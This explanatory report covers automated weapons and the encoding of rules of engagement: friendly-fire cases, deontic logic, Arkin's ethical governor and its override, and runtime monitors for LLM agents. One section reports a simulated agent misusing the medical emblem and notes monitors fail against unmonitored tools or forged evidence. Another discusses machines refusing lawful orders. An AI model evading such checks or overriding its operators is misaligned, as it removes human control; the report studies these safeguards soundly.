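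Distrusting the system also has risks. Hawley accepts that a crew that supervises too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, and the Vincennes's crew overlooked a correct altitude reading. He wants operators to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

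### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked the Houthis in Yemen, who had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired an interceptor at each. One jet's two crew members ejected before it was hit. The other interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

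Much of the ship's data was missing or wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and Link 16 had failed repeatedly, and that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". As with the friendly jet in the invented doctrine statement, they looked like targets because they lacked an identification, but this time the fault was in the ship's equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

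The investigators still blamed the captain's decision to shoot, which they called wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". They also found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to break it off. During that time somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so an order after that call may have come too late for either jet.

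The crew had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training, cohesion and backup for the captain as causes but does not mention the IFF fault.

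Both the data and the people failed. It is harder to tell whether a pre-set rule also failed, because the Navy has withheld many of the investigation's conclusions. The published accounts describe a decision by the captain and do not mention an automatic launch. If they are right, human approval failed to prevent the mistake because the captain relied on the same wrong identification that an automatic mode would have used.

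### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew ejected safely. US Central Command called it apparent friendly fire and said that Kuwait had acknowledged it, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service still listed all three as friendly-fire losses in September.

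The shootdown may not have involved an automated weapon. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and Kuwait's forces were on high alert.

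Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reported that investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' routes and whether the two sides could communicate. Until they publish their findings, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the rule, the data or the pilot was at fault.

### Why the method suits missiles better than people

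These systems work as well as they do partly because few harmless things fly low and fast towards a warship. A short list of sensor readings can therefore pick out most of the threats. Friendly forces can carry transponders that identify them. The area around a ship is small, and its crew can usually find out what else is in it.

CNAS describes two other American weapons that show how much the setting matters. CAPTOR, which the Navy introduced in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilian vessels operated at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any it recognised. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because the risk of hitting something else grew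 with the area and duration of the search.

Automated defences can also work on land if they target objects rather than people. The US Army has used a version of Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Its ammunition destroys itself in the air so that it doesn't fall on people nearby. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and can hold fire if the rocket is heading for open ground.

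A street full of people offers almost none of these advantages. Fighters and civilians walk at the same speed and may wear the same clothes. Civilians do not carry transponders, so the lack of a reply does not help distinguish them from fighters. Harmless people usually far outnumber attackers, as friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles in 2003, but a sensor has much less information with which to tell them apart. A fighter can also surrender or collapse from a wound after a system has classed him as a target, and the system would then need to recognise that he no longer is one.

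## Translating the rules into logic a machine can apply

Under the invented doctrine statement in the previous section, the weapon checks five sensor readings and then fires. Rules for attacking targets on land usually have more conditions, come from several authorities and contain exceptions. Before a machine can apply them, someone has to write them in a formal language and decide what the machine should do when they conflict.

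### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Deontic logic is the logic of what someone may, must or must not do. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s, with operators for permission, obligation and prohibition, according to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*. O(a) means that action a is obligatory. The action is forbidden, written F(a), when there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted, written P(a), when it is not forbidden.

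These definitions do not tell a program how to treat an action that no rule mentions. Its designers have to add a separate rule that permits or forbids such actions by default, for example "firing is forbidden unless some rule permits it".

Most rules of engagement are conditional, so an engineer writes them in the form "if these conditions hold, then P(fire)", where P means "it is permitted to". If any condition fails, the rule has no effect. Each rule also needs a switch that shows whether it belongs to the current mission. A rule that requires a warning in the minute before firing also needs a record of recent events and a logic that can refer to time.

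*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of the obligations of self-driving cars, notes that standard deontic logic has many well-known paradoxes. One of them affects a sensible pair of military rules: troops must not fire in the village, but if they do fire there, they must use only rifles. If the troops fire, the second rule obliges them to fire rifles. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to do something is also an obligation to do whatever it entails, and firing rifles entails firing, so the troops are obliged both to fire and not to fire.

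Logicians have devised richer systems to avoid such results, though few have working software. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) uses one of these systems to restate part of Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel had published as equations of motion. The rules would supposedly prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Such rules suit formal treatment because a car can measure distance and speed.

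A simpler method is to use the deontic words only as labels. Each rule gets the label "permission", "prohibition" or "obligation" and an ordinary yes-or-no condition that the program tests.

### One rule in full

Here is an invented rule of engagement: "Forces may attack vehicles of the declared hostile force inside Area Red with an approved weapon, but not within 200 metres of a protected site."

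Let v be a vehicle and w a weapon. The rule has four conditions.

| Condition | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Hostile(v) | The system is at least 95% certain that v belongs to the declared hostile force |
| InArea(v) | The position of v is inside the stored boundary of Area Red |
| NearSite(v) | v is less than 200 metres from a site on the no-strike list |
| Approved(w) | w is on the mission's list of weapons |

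With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule becomes:

**Rule 1.** If Hostile(v) ∧ InArea(v) ∧ ¬NearSite(v) ∧ Approved(w), then P(fire(v, w)).

Any action the rules do not explicitly permit is prohibited by default. For example, a drone may fire an approved missile at a hostile truck in Area Red if the truck is 300 metres from a clinic, but not if it is 150 metres away.

The engineer had to make several choices that the English sentence left open. The order doesn't specify the 95% figure, whether to measure the 200 metres from the clinic's wall or its centre, or how much to allow for errors in the truck's position.

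The engineer must also decide what the program does if the no-strike list is missing, as it was aboard the gunship at Kunduz. A program that searches an empty list will find no site within 200 metres of anything, so ¬NearSite(v) will be true for every vehicle in the city. A safer program would add a third value, "unknown", and permit an attack only if it had a list and had found the vehicle to be more than 200 metres from every site on it.

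### Adding an exception and a caveat

Now suppose the commander adds a self-defence rule, and Nation B, a coalition member, does not let its aircraft fire into towns.

**Rule 2.** If Attacking(v), then P(fire(v, w)).

**Rule 3.** If FromB(w) ∧ InTown(v), then F(fire(v, w)).

Attacking(v) means the people in the vehicle are committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent. A real self-defence rule would also require the force to be necessary and proportionate.

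Rule 2 permits fire at an attacking truck even if it is parked beside the clinic, because the 200-metre distance from a protected site is only a condition of the permission in Rule 1. If the engineer had written that limit as a separate prohibition, it would have conflicted with Rule 2. The commander's original sentence fits either version, and only he can say which he meant.

Rule 3 can conflict with Rules 1 and 2. A hostile truck in a town inside Area Red is firing at a convoy, and the only weapon within reach is an approved missile on Nation B's drone. The truck is not near a protected site. Rules 1 and 2 permit the shot, but Rule 3 forbids it. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including permission to fire at the clinic, so the program needs a way to rank the rules.

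| Ranking | Result for the truck |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions override permissions | Hold fire |
| Self-defence overrides everything | Fire |
| The higher authority prevails | Hold fire, if Nation B's government outranks the coalition commander |
| The later rule prevails | Depends on which message arrived last |
| The more specific rule prevails | Undecided, since Rule 2 covers attackers anywhere and Rule 3 covers any vehicle in a town |
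| A person decides | Wait for an answer |

Lawyers could defend most of these. Nation B may have intended its caveat only for planned attacks. The best solution is to ask and, if it did, add "unless Attacking(v)" to Rule 3. Programmers have long known how to write general rules with exceptions. In 1986, for example, Sergot and Kowalski expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

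An advantage of formal rules is that a program can check them for conflicts before the mission. The three rules contain seven yes-or-no conditions, which gives 128 combinations. In 17 of them, one rule permits the shot and another forbids it, and in 16 of those 17 the vehicle is attacking. Staff officers could raise these conflicts with Nation B before anyone takes off. With written orders, they may not discover the conflict until the convoy calls for help.

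### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known attempt to build such a system. His group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army Research Office, had a prototype running in simulation by 2009. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it works in these steps:

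1. It receives the proposed attack, the sensor data and the details of the mission.
2. An evidence generator turns these into statements, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". Each identification comes with a measure of certainty, which has to reach a threshold set for the mission.
3. The governor retrieves the active rules. Long-term memory holds the law of war and the standing rules of engagement, and short-term memory holds the rules for the mission.
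4. A constraint interpreter tests the rules against the evidence.
5. If the attack passes, another component estimates the civilian harm and looks for a way to reduce it.
6. A "lethality permitter" lets the attack through or blocks it. If it blocks the attack, the governor reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

Each rule has a label, "prohibition" or "obligation", and a condition in ordinary propositional logic. The test in step 4 is that no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does:

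**¬Forbid₁ ∧ ¬Forbid₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Forbidₘ ∧ (Require₁ ∨ Require₂ ∨ … ∨ Requireₙ)**

where ∨ means "or". One prohibition is enough to stop an attack, however many obligations call for it. If Rule 3 were among the prohibitions, the governor would let the truck go on firing at the convoy.

The second half of the test is stricter than default prohibition. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that any lethal action by an uncrewed system "must be obligatory and not solely permissible". Rules of engagement mostly give permission, and a soldier who may attack a convoy can still let it pass. To use the governor, a commander has to turn that permission into an order to attack convoys in a given area. This gives him a complete list of what the machine will attack. But the machine has no general discretion to spare a lawful target, so he has to foresee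 when he would want it to spare one.

### Estimating civilian harm

The governor compares expected civilian harm with the target's "military necessity", a score from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a score of 1 allowed no collateral damage, 2 allowed low damage, 3 and 4 medium damage, and 5 high damage. The developers described these limits as purely hypothetical.

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position from which that weapon would work, discards those that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is within the limit, the program returns that weapon and position. Otherwise, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack.

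This procedure finds the least harmful position for the most effective weapon that stays within the limit. It does not check whether a smaller weapon would do, so it does not find the least harmful way to carry out an attack. This matters because the law requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm down. The omission affected one of the prototype's demonstrations.

### The simulated missions

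Arkin's group demonstrated the governor with a simulated uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The aircraft's controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to block.

In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the prohibition on attacking cultural property applied. The scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a Taliban funeral.

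In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and an occupied taxi to the south. The targets had a necessity score of 2, so only low collateral damage was acceptable. The governor rejected a position from which a GBU-12 would have damaged the hospital. It then found a position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

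The prototype's hypothetical weapon data show what it did not consider.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a convoy of 2 to 4 vehicles | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

A Hellfire might have spared the taxi. If each missile had an independent 20% chance of success, one would probably have failed, but all four would have had about a 59% chance. Given those odds, a commander might still have preferred the bomb, but the program selected it without comparing the two options.

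Both scenarios show that the software applied its rules as its designers intended. They are weak evidence that it would behave well in a war, because the simulation handled the hardest parts by identifying the people in the cemetery as enemy fighters and giving the governor the hospital's location. People had also set the necessity score and the limits on harm. The developers called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research and expected technology to achieve it eventually. Arkin and his co-authors described the work as a proof of concept whose rules were not meant for the battlefield in their existing form.

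### Overriding the governor

The governor sets a variable called permission to fire. An operator may have information that the governor lacks, so Arkin and colleagues designed an override that reverses the variable.

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Weapon cannot fire |

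One operator can override the system to stop an attack at once, but overriding it to release an attack that the governor has blocked requires separate coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must first read an explanation of each rule he would be breaking and tick it off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities and lawyers, which Arkin told Hyman, a science journalist, would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks. Arkin and colleagues also suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override for blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by failing to fire.

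Under the logic in the table, an override meant to stop an attack can end up permitting it. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor detects a cemetery and changes its own setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses the new setting too, and the weapon can fire without the two authorisations. Separate commands for "stop" and "release" would avoid this problem, as long as "stop" always prevailed.

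The override belongs to a larger "responsibility advisor", which briefs operators before a mission. In the partly built 2009 version, an operator logged in, chose a mission, clicked through its obligations one by one, reviewed any prohibitions that had changed since training, and typed his name to accept responsibility. In the only reported trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced user. The trial showed that the advisor displayed the right rules, but it did not test whether people who used it would follow those rules more often, which Arkin and colleagues left for later experiments.

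### Should a machine refuse an order?

A governor that blocks an attack an operator has ordered overrides that order. Arkin and colleagues think a machine should refuse unethical orders, as soldiers must refuse obviously illegal ones. But a soldier who refuses decides for himself, while the governor applies rules that people encoded earlier instead of the operator's later order. Its designers therefore have to decide whose instructions take precedence and who may change them.

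Grimal and Pollard go further in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), proposing "robot rules of engagement", a series of separate checks on an order, each making one calculation. The machine would keep verifying the target and reassessing whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate. It would also look for signs that the person giving the order was acting out of revenge or self-preservation, or had made a mistake. They argue that it should reject an order affected by human error even if carrying it out would be lawful. Armies do not agree on when soldiers may disobey, so designers have no single standard to copy. Grimal and Pollard note that an American soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose.

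They compare their proposal to the systems that stop an aircraft from stalling when the pilot makes a mistake. They acknowledge in a footnote that such a system malfunctioned on the Boeing 737 Max, which led to the grounding of the whole fleet. A weapon that wrongly refuses an order could likewise lead to deaths, for example by leaving a convoy undefended. The proposal also depends on future machines capable enough to count as conscious at first sight, and nobody knows how a machine could reliably detect that an order is motivated by revenge.

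Checking who gave an order is much easier. At Kunduz, a program that did this would have rejected the ground commander's declaration that the men at the hospital were hostile, because he had no authority to make it. But the controller then cited self-defence, which needed no higher approval. The program would have had to accept the commander's word that an Afghan convoy was under attack, or find a way to check it.

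### Rules that a sequence of actions can break

Arkin's prototype evaluates one proposed attack at a time, but some violations consist of several individually acceptable actions. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that arranges medical evacuations for a military headquarters. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo list, where a written note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft over the line. Carrying ammunition under a medical marking misuses the emblem, but no single step shows that the aircraft is doing so.

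Their software turns each clause of a policy into conditions about place, time and the meaning of text. It tests each proposed action on a copy of the situation and lets the agent proceed only if the combined result is acceptable. It can also report uncertainty.

In simulated missions, the full set of checks blocked every attempted violation, and the researchers observed no false alarms. With only one or two of the three types of check, a substantial share of the attempts succeeded. An agent that had not been told the policy broke it in most missions without the software and in none with it. After a refusal, the agent found an acceptable way to finish in four out of five cases. Kekatos and colleagues designed the simulations themselves, and they warn that the protection fails if the agent has tools that the software does not monitor or if somebody forges the evidence. The agents handle paperwork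 and planning and do not control weapons.

The same approach appears in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which describes checkers that block a forbidden action at the point where a language model's output would become a command. The paper also describes "behavioural contracts", under which the agent complies with at least a stated probability, because a model that behaves partly at random cannot be guaranteed to comply every time. A checker that is separate from the model blocks every forbidden action the model proposes, provided the checker has the right information.

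### Rules of engagement as signed instruments

Under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, a planner would write a mission plan in the usual format and pair paragraphs of it with programmable rules. The officer who approves the plan would sign it cryptographically, and the signature would link the rules to a particular registered weapon. The rules of engagement and the commander's intent would be signed in the same way.

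Software called a legal interlock would then test each action before the weapon took it. It would allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to a central system for a decision. A machine-learning component could make the result stricter but could never turn a denial into permission. The interlock would record which version of the rule it applied in each decision, so investigators could at least see whether a weapon had used an old version after a commander changed the rule.

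The proposal addresses two other problems raised by the rules above:

- Coalition caveats. Each country's weapons would run the same version of the agreed caveats, so Nation B's drone and its allies' systems would both have Rule 3. Somebody would still have to rank it against self-defence.
- Approval by several officers. A "conjunction clause" would divide the credential for certain attacks among several interlocks, such as one for the commander and one for a legal officer. The weapon could fire only after enough of them had each contributed a share.

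The two officers' consent may be weaker than it seems, because each interlock contributes its share when its own rules allow the attack. Unless those rules refer the case to a person, the officers have consented only to rules written earlier. If both interlocks use the same mistaken identification, both will allow the attack. Collecting the shares would presumably also need a working connection, which a jammed drone may not have.

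Blycha and colleagues propose putting a chip inside the weapon that would apply the last rules received if the weapon lost contact. The weapon's authority to act would end at preset limits, such as when a set time ran out or the weapon left a set area. Their worked example is an unarmed, uncrewed search and rescue aircraft in the mountains. They are leaving lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

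They also acknowledge that an interlock doesn't constrain anything the drafter forgot to include, and that a poorly drafted one can do more harm than it prevents. The commander and the legal officer would still make the judgements about distinction and proportionality. The claims that the design prevents certain failures still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks on the design.

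### What exists and what is proposed

Navies already use simple if-then rules in weapons such as Aegis. The more ambitious systems are at earlier stages.

| System | What people have built | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | A prototype that ran in simulation | Use in a real weapon, with sensors good enough to supply its evidence |
| Responsibility advisor | Part of the software for briefing operators | Use of the two-person override in a real weapon |
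| Monitor by Kekatos and colleagues | Working software, tested in simulated missions | Use with agents in a real headquarters |
| Robot rules of engagement | Nothing reported | The whole series of checks on orders |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | A version under test in simulations of AI agents, with no results published yet | Signed rules of engagement, chips in weapons and approval by several officers |

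Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department would use his work. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Hyman. He told Robohub, a robotics website, that his group had also developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

### What the logic guarantees

Engineers can try to prove that a program will never fire unless its encoded rules allow it. For a small set of yes-or-no conditions like those in Rules 1 to 3, they can do this by checking every combination. A successful proof gives a stronger guarantee than training can give for soldiers, because it still holds at the end of a four-day battle, when soldiers are exhausted. The guarantee applies only if the weapon cannot fire without passing the check.

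The guarantee covers only firing that the rules forbid. A program that never fires would satisfy it, so the proof does not assure the convoy that the drone will defend it.

It also assumes the inputs are correct. If each of Rule 1's four conditions relies on a reading that is correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four readings will be correct only about 81% of the time. In the other cases, the program still follows its rules exactly, but at least one of the readings it applies them to is wrong.

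Finally, the proof shows only that the program follows the formula, which may not express what the commander meant. Even if engineers had proved that the Patriot computer applied its missile criteria without error, it would still have classified the British Tornado as a missile because the criteria were too broad.

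## Judgements the encoded rules leave open, and narrowing the task to avoid them

A program can measure a truck's distance from a clinic and compare it with 200 metres, but it has no similar way to measure whether the people in the truck mean to attack. The invented Rule 2 represents that question as a yes-or-no condition, Attacking(v), but somebody or something still has to supply the answer. Rules of engagement and the law behind them contain many such conditions. Designers can try to build a machine that makes these judgements itself, or a person can make them beforehand and let the machine operate only while they remain valid.

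### Why rules are hard to follow

Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow the laws of war because they are so good at following rules without noticing how. *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems) describes three difficulties for a machine: the rules are of many kinds, the meanings of their words shift, and nobody can apply one rule without considering the others. He is writing about law, but all three difficulties affect rules of engagement too.

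Some rules are completely concrete. Schieman's example is the computer instruction "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right." Anyone who understands it knows when it applies and what to do. A moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" covers countless situations without naming any of them. Most laws fall somewhere between the two. In the Sanremo handbook, the rule on entering another country's waters is close to the computer instruction, while the order on the soldier's card to "minimize" civilian harm is closer to the moral rule. An engineer can encode the first with a map, but has no obvious way to encode the second.

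The wording of the rules also leaves room for judgement. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. Schieman cites research showing that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, so the meaning may vary from one community to another.

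"Hostile intent" has the same problem. An engineer might replace it with "any boat within 500 yards that is approaching at more than 25 knots", which a machine can test. But a weapon following that rule would fire on harmless boats in a port where fishermen habitually race past warships, and in another port it might miss a suicide boat that drifts up slowly. Adding a qualification often brings the vagueness back. Schieman tells his son not to hit people, but he doesn't mean the boy can never defend himself. If he adds an exception for when hitting is "strictly necessary", his son has to work out what that means.

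Finally, a rule's effect depends on other rules and on how people have interpreted it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, and a US Army manual of 1956 adopted that reading. A machine that had only the text would be unlikely to infer that ban.

Schieman's best example concerns vehicles carrying wounded fighters. The red cross and red crescent mark medical vehicles that forces must not attack. He reports that in counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be used for medical care, because the enemy used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. He considers this legally justifiable, but the law also protects fighters whose wounds have put them out of action, with or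 without an emblem. A soldier watching an unmarked van therefore has to reconcile the rule on emblems, the protection of the wounded and the local permission to fire, while guessing the van's purpose.

Schieman, writing soon after the release of ChatGPT, acknowledged that machines might overcome these difficulties sooner than anyone expected. Large language models can now sensibly interpret a word like "reasonable" when given a description of a case. But a weapon would first have to produce an accurate description from its sensor data, and its owners would need evidence that its interpretations were reliable.

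### Weighing civilian harm against a changing plan

To apply the principle of proportionality, a machine would need values for both the civilian harm and the military advantage. A program can use the weapon's blast and the number of people nearby to estimate some of the harm. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

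The military advantage is harder to encode because it depends on what else the commander is doing. The ICRC gives an example in a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. A force sends loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target, against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The commander may take the larger attack into account when judging the military advantage of destroying each radar.

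If he cancels the larger attack after the loitering weapons have taken off, destroying a radar achieves much less, but the same families still live next to it. A strike that was proportionate at launch may have become excessive, even though the weapon's camera would show no change. Somebody would have to send the weapon a new value for the target. Arkin's ethical governor depends on people in the same way, since they supply its score for military necessity.

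Even with up-to-date information, an engineer would have to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify, because the law sets no ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage. Some states say that attackers should measure the advantage from "an attack as a whole", but governments and lawyers disagree about how much of a campaign that phrase includes.

### Surrender, wounds and the unforeseen

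A soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or by collapsing from a wound.

No treaty prescribes a single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A wounded man may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. People can misread these actions too, but they can also consider what happened a moment earlier and what they would do in the other person's place.

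Civilians can change status too, losing their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether they are doing so may depend on their reasons. The ICRC's example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

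Designers can add exceptions only for situations they have seen or imagined. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island heard a small drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin overhead and expected shells to follow. They waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at it to surrender. Few people drafting rules of engagement before then would have thought to cover surrender to an unmanned aircraft. The sailors watching the drone's video understood at once that the soldiers were surrendering, although they had never seen anything like it.

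A machine could apply default prohibition to what its sensors detect, holding fire whenever a situation is unfamiliar. This works if the machine can classify the situation as unfamiliar. The Patriot computer that classified the British Tornado as a missile flagged nothing unusual, because the aircraft matched its criteria for a missile.

### How good does a machine have to be?

Soldiers also get these judgements wrong. Arkin therefore argues that a robot only has to be better than the people it replaces, not perfect. He cites survey data on soldiers' attitudes, and adds that a robot could have better sensors and would not panic. Schieman finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason for building such weapons than the chance to reduce avoidable harm.

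Arkin's reply works against anyone who would reject a machine merely because it makes mistakes. It is most convincing for tasks where observers can count the mistakes that machines and people make. If an automated gun mistook fewer aircraft for missiles than human crews did in the same waters, that would be a good reason to use it. The reply also works where soldiers know the right answer but are too frightened, angry or tired to act on it.

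Comparing total mistakes is less convincing when people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a force meets 1,000 people, 20 of whom are trying to surrender. Human soldiers wrongly shoot 30 of the 1,000, including 2 who are surrendering. A machine wrongly shoots only 20, but they are the 20 who are surrendering, so nobody can surrender to it. An army could hardly defend that by pointing to the lower total, and enemies who learned of it would have reason to keep fighting. The comparison therefore has to cover each type of judgement separately. This is hard to do for proportionality because experts often disagree about which decisions were mistakes.

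Schieman also points out that soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it requires. He thinks this ability matters morally even when they use it poorly. It also matters in practice, because a soldier who knows the rule can recognise a case his instructors never mentioned.

A supporter of the machine could answer that it doesn't need to understand the rules, because a commander only wants it to comply with them. It might learn to do so from a large set of lawful and unlawful attacks, without containing any explicit rule. Schieman is "somewhat sympathetic" to this, since everyone might be better off with such machines than with human soldiers. But he worries that the machine would learn only something close to the rule. It might learn not to attack civilians in the situations it had seen, but with exceptions elsewhere that engineers could not find by inspecting it. He adds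 that such systems handle cases that resemble their training data much better than new ones.

That makes the argument from compliance strong for a weapon that repeatedly meets a small range of situations, but weak for one that patrols a town. Schieman's claim about new cases describes the technology of a few years ago and may become less true. His worry about inspection also applies to more capable systems, because a rare exception can go undetected through many tests.

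Armed forces already set thresholds for expected civilian harm above which a more senior officer must approve a strike. Below the threshold, the local commander still has to judge whether the target is worth that harm. Supporters can also argue that these thresholds show a number can usefully limit a dangerous decision, and that an engineer could easily give a machine the same limit. But if a machine fires whenever the estimate is below the limit, nobody has judged whether the target is worth the harm, unless somebody did so for that kind of target before the machine took off.

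### Making the judgement beforehand

A commander can avoid many of these problems by giving the machine less to judge. He decides himself that certain objects in a certain place are lawful targets, and activates the machine only where that decision will still be correct when it fires.

The ICRC derives this approach from the law. It argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon system begins when a person activates the system, because after that nobody assesses the individual strikes. A UN protocol on mines applies several rules from the moment when soldiers lay the mine, not when it explodes. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but if the ICRC is right, users must ensure at activation that every possible strike would be lawful. They have to consider anything that might trigger the system, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, including any changes they can reasonably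 foresee. They can do this only if the number of possibilities is small, so the ICRC wants limits like these:

| Limit | How it helps the user judge in advance |
|---|---|
| Type of target | A tank or warship is nearly always a military objective. A lorry that carries troops in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon |
| Area | The user can find out who and what is in it |
| Duration | People have less time to arrive, and the commander's plan has less time to change |
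| Number of strikes | The user has fewer possible results to weigh, and an error in the target profile can do less damage |
| No civilians present | The user has much less civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage |
| Supervision | A person can cancel the attack if the earlier judgement turns out to be wrong |

The limit on target type is the most important because it avoids the words that are hardest to encode. Lawyers call tanks, warships and military radars military objectives "by nature". Other objects, such as a hill, a hotel full of troops or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross, become military objectives only through their location, use or purpose. Before the bridge is attacked, somebody has to work out whether the enemy intends to cross it. An army that limits its machines to objectives by nature does not need them to make that judgement, but it also cannot use them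 against the requisitioned lorries and buildings on which many armies depend.

The Navy had already taken this approach with the CAPTOR mine, because it answered the difficult question when it chose where to lay the mine. The ICRC says most autonomous weapon systems in use today are similar. They attack missiles, radars or warships, generally away from civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them and can intervene.

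Land mines show that limits can be too weak. The ICRC regards a mine set off by a person stepping on it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. States restricted such mines in 1980, and in 1996 they added requirements for fencing and monitoring, and limits on how long some mines could remain active. A large majority of states decided that this was still not enough, and in 1997 they agreed on a treaty banning mines triggered by people. Mines designed for vehicles remained legal. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions relies on limits for certain weapons, exempting some with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to detect and attack a single object and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

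Limiting the area or time in which an automated weapon operates does not solve the problem of surrender. A soldier can raise his hands in a small area as easily as in a large one, and within a minute of the weapon's arrival.

### How a judgement goes out of date

Suppose a scout confirms that a one-kilometre square of open country contains no civilians. An autonomous weapon system then starts searching it for enemy vehicles. In each hour, there is a 5% chance that at least one civilian enters, independent of the other hours.

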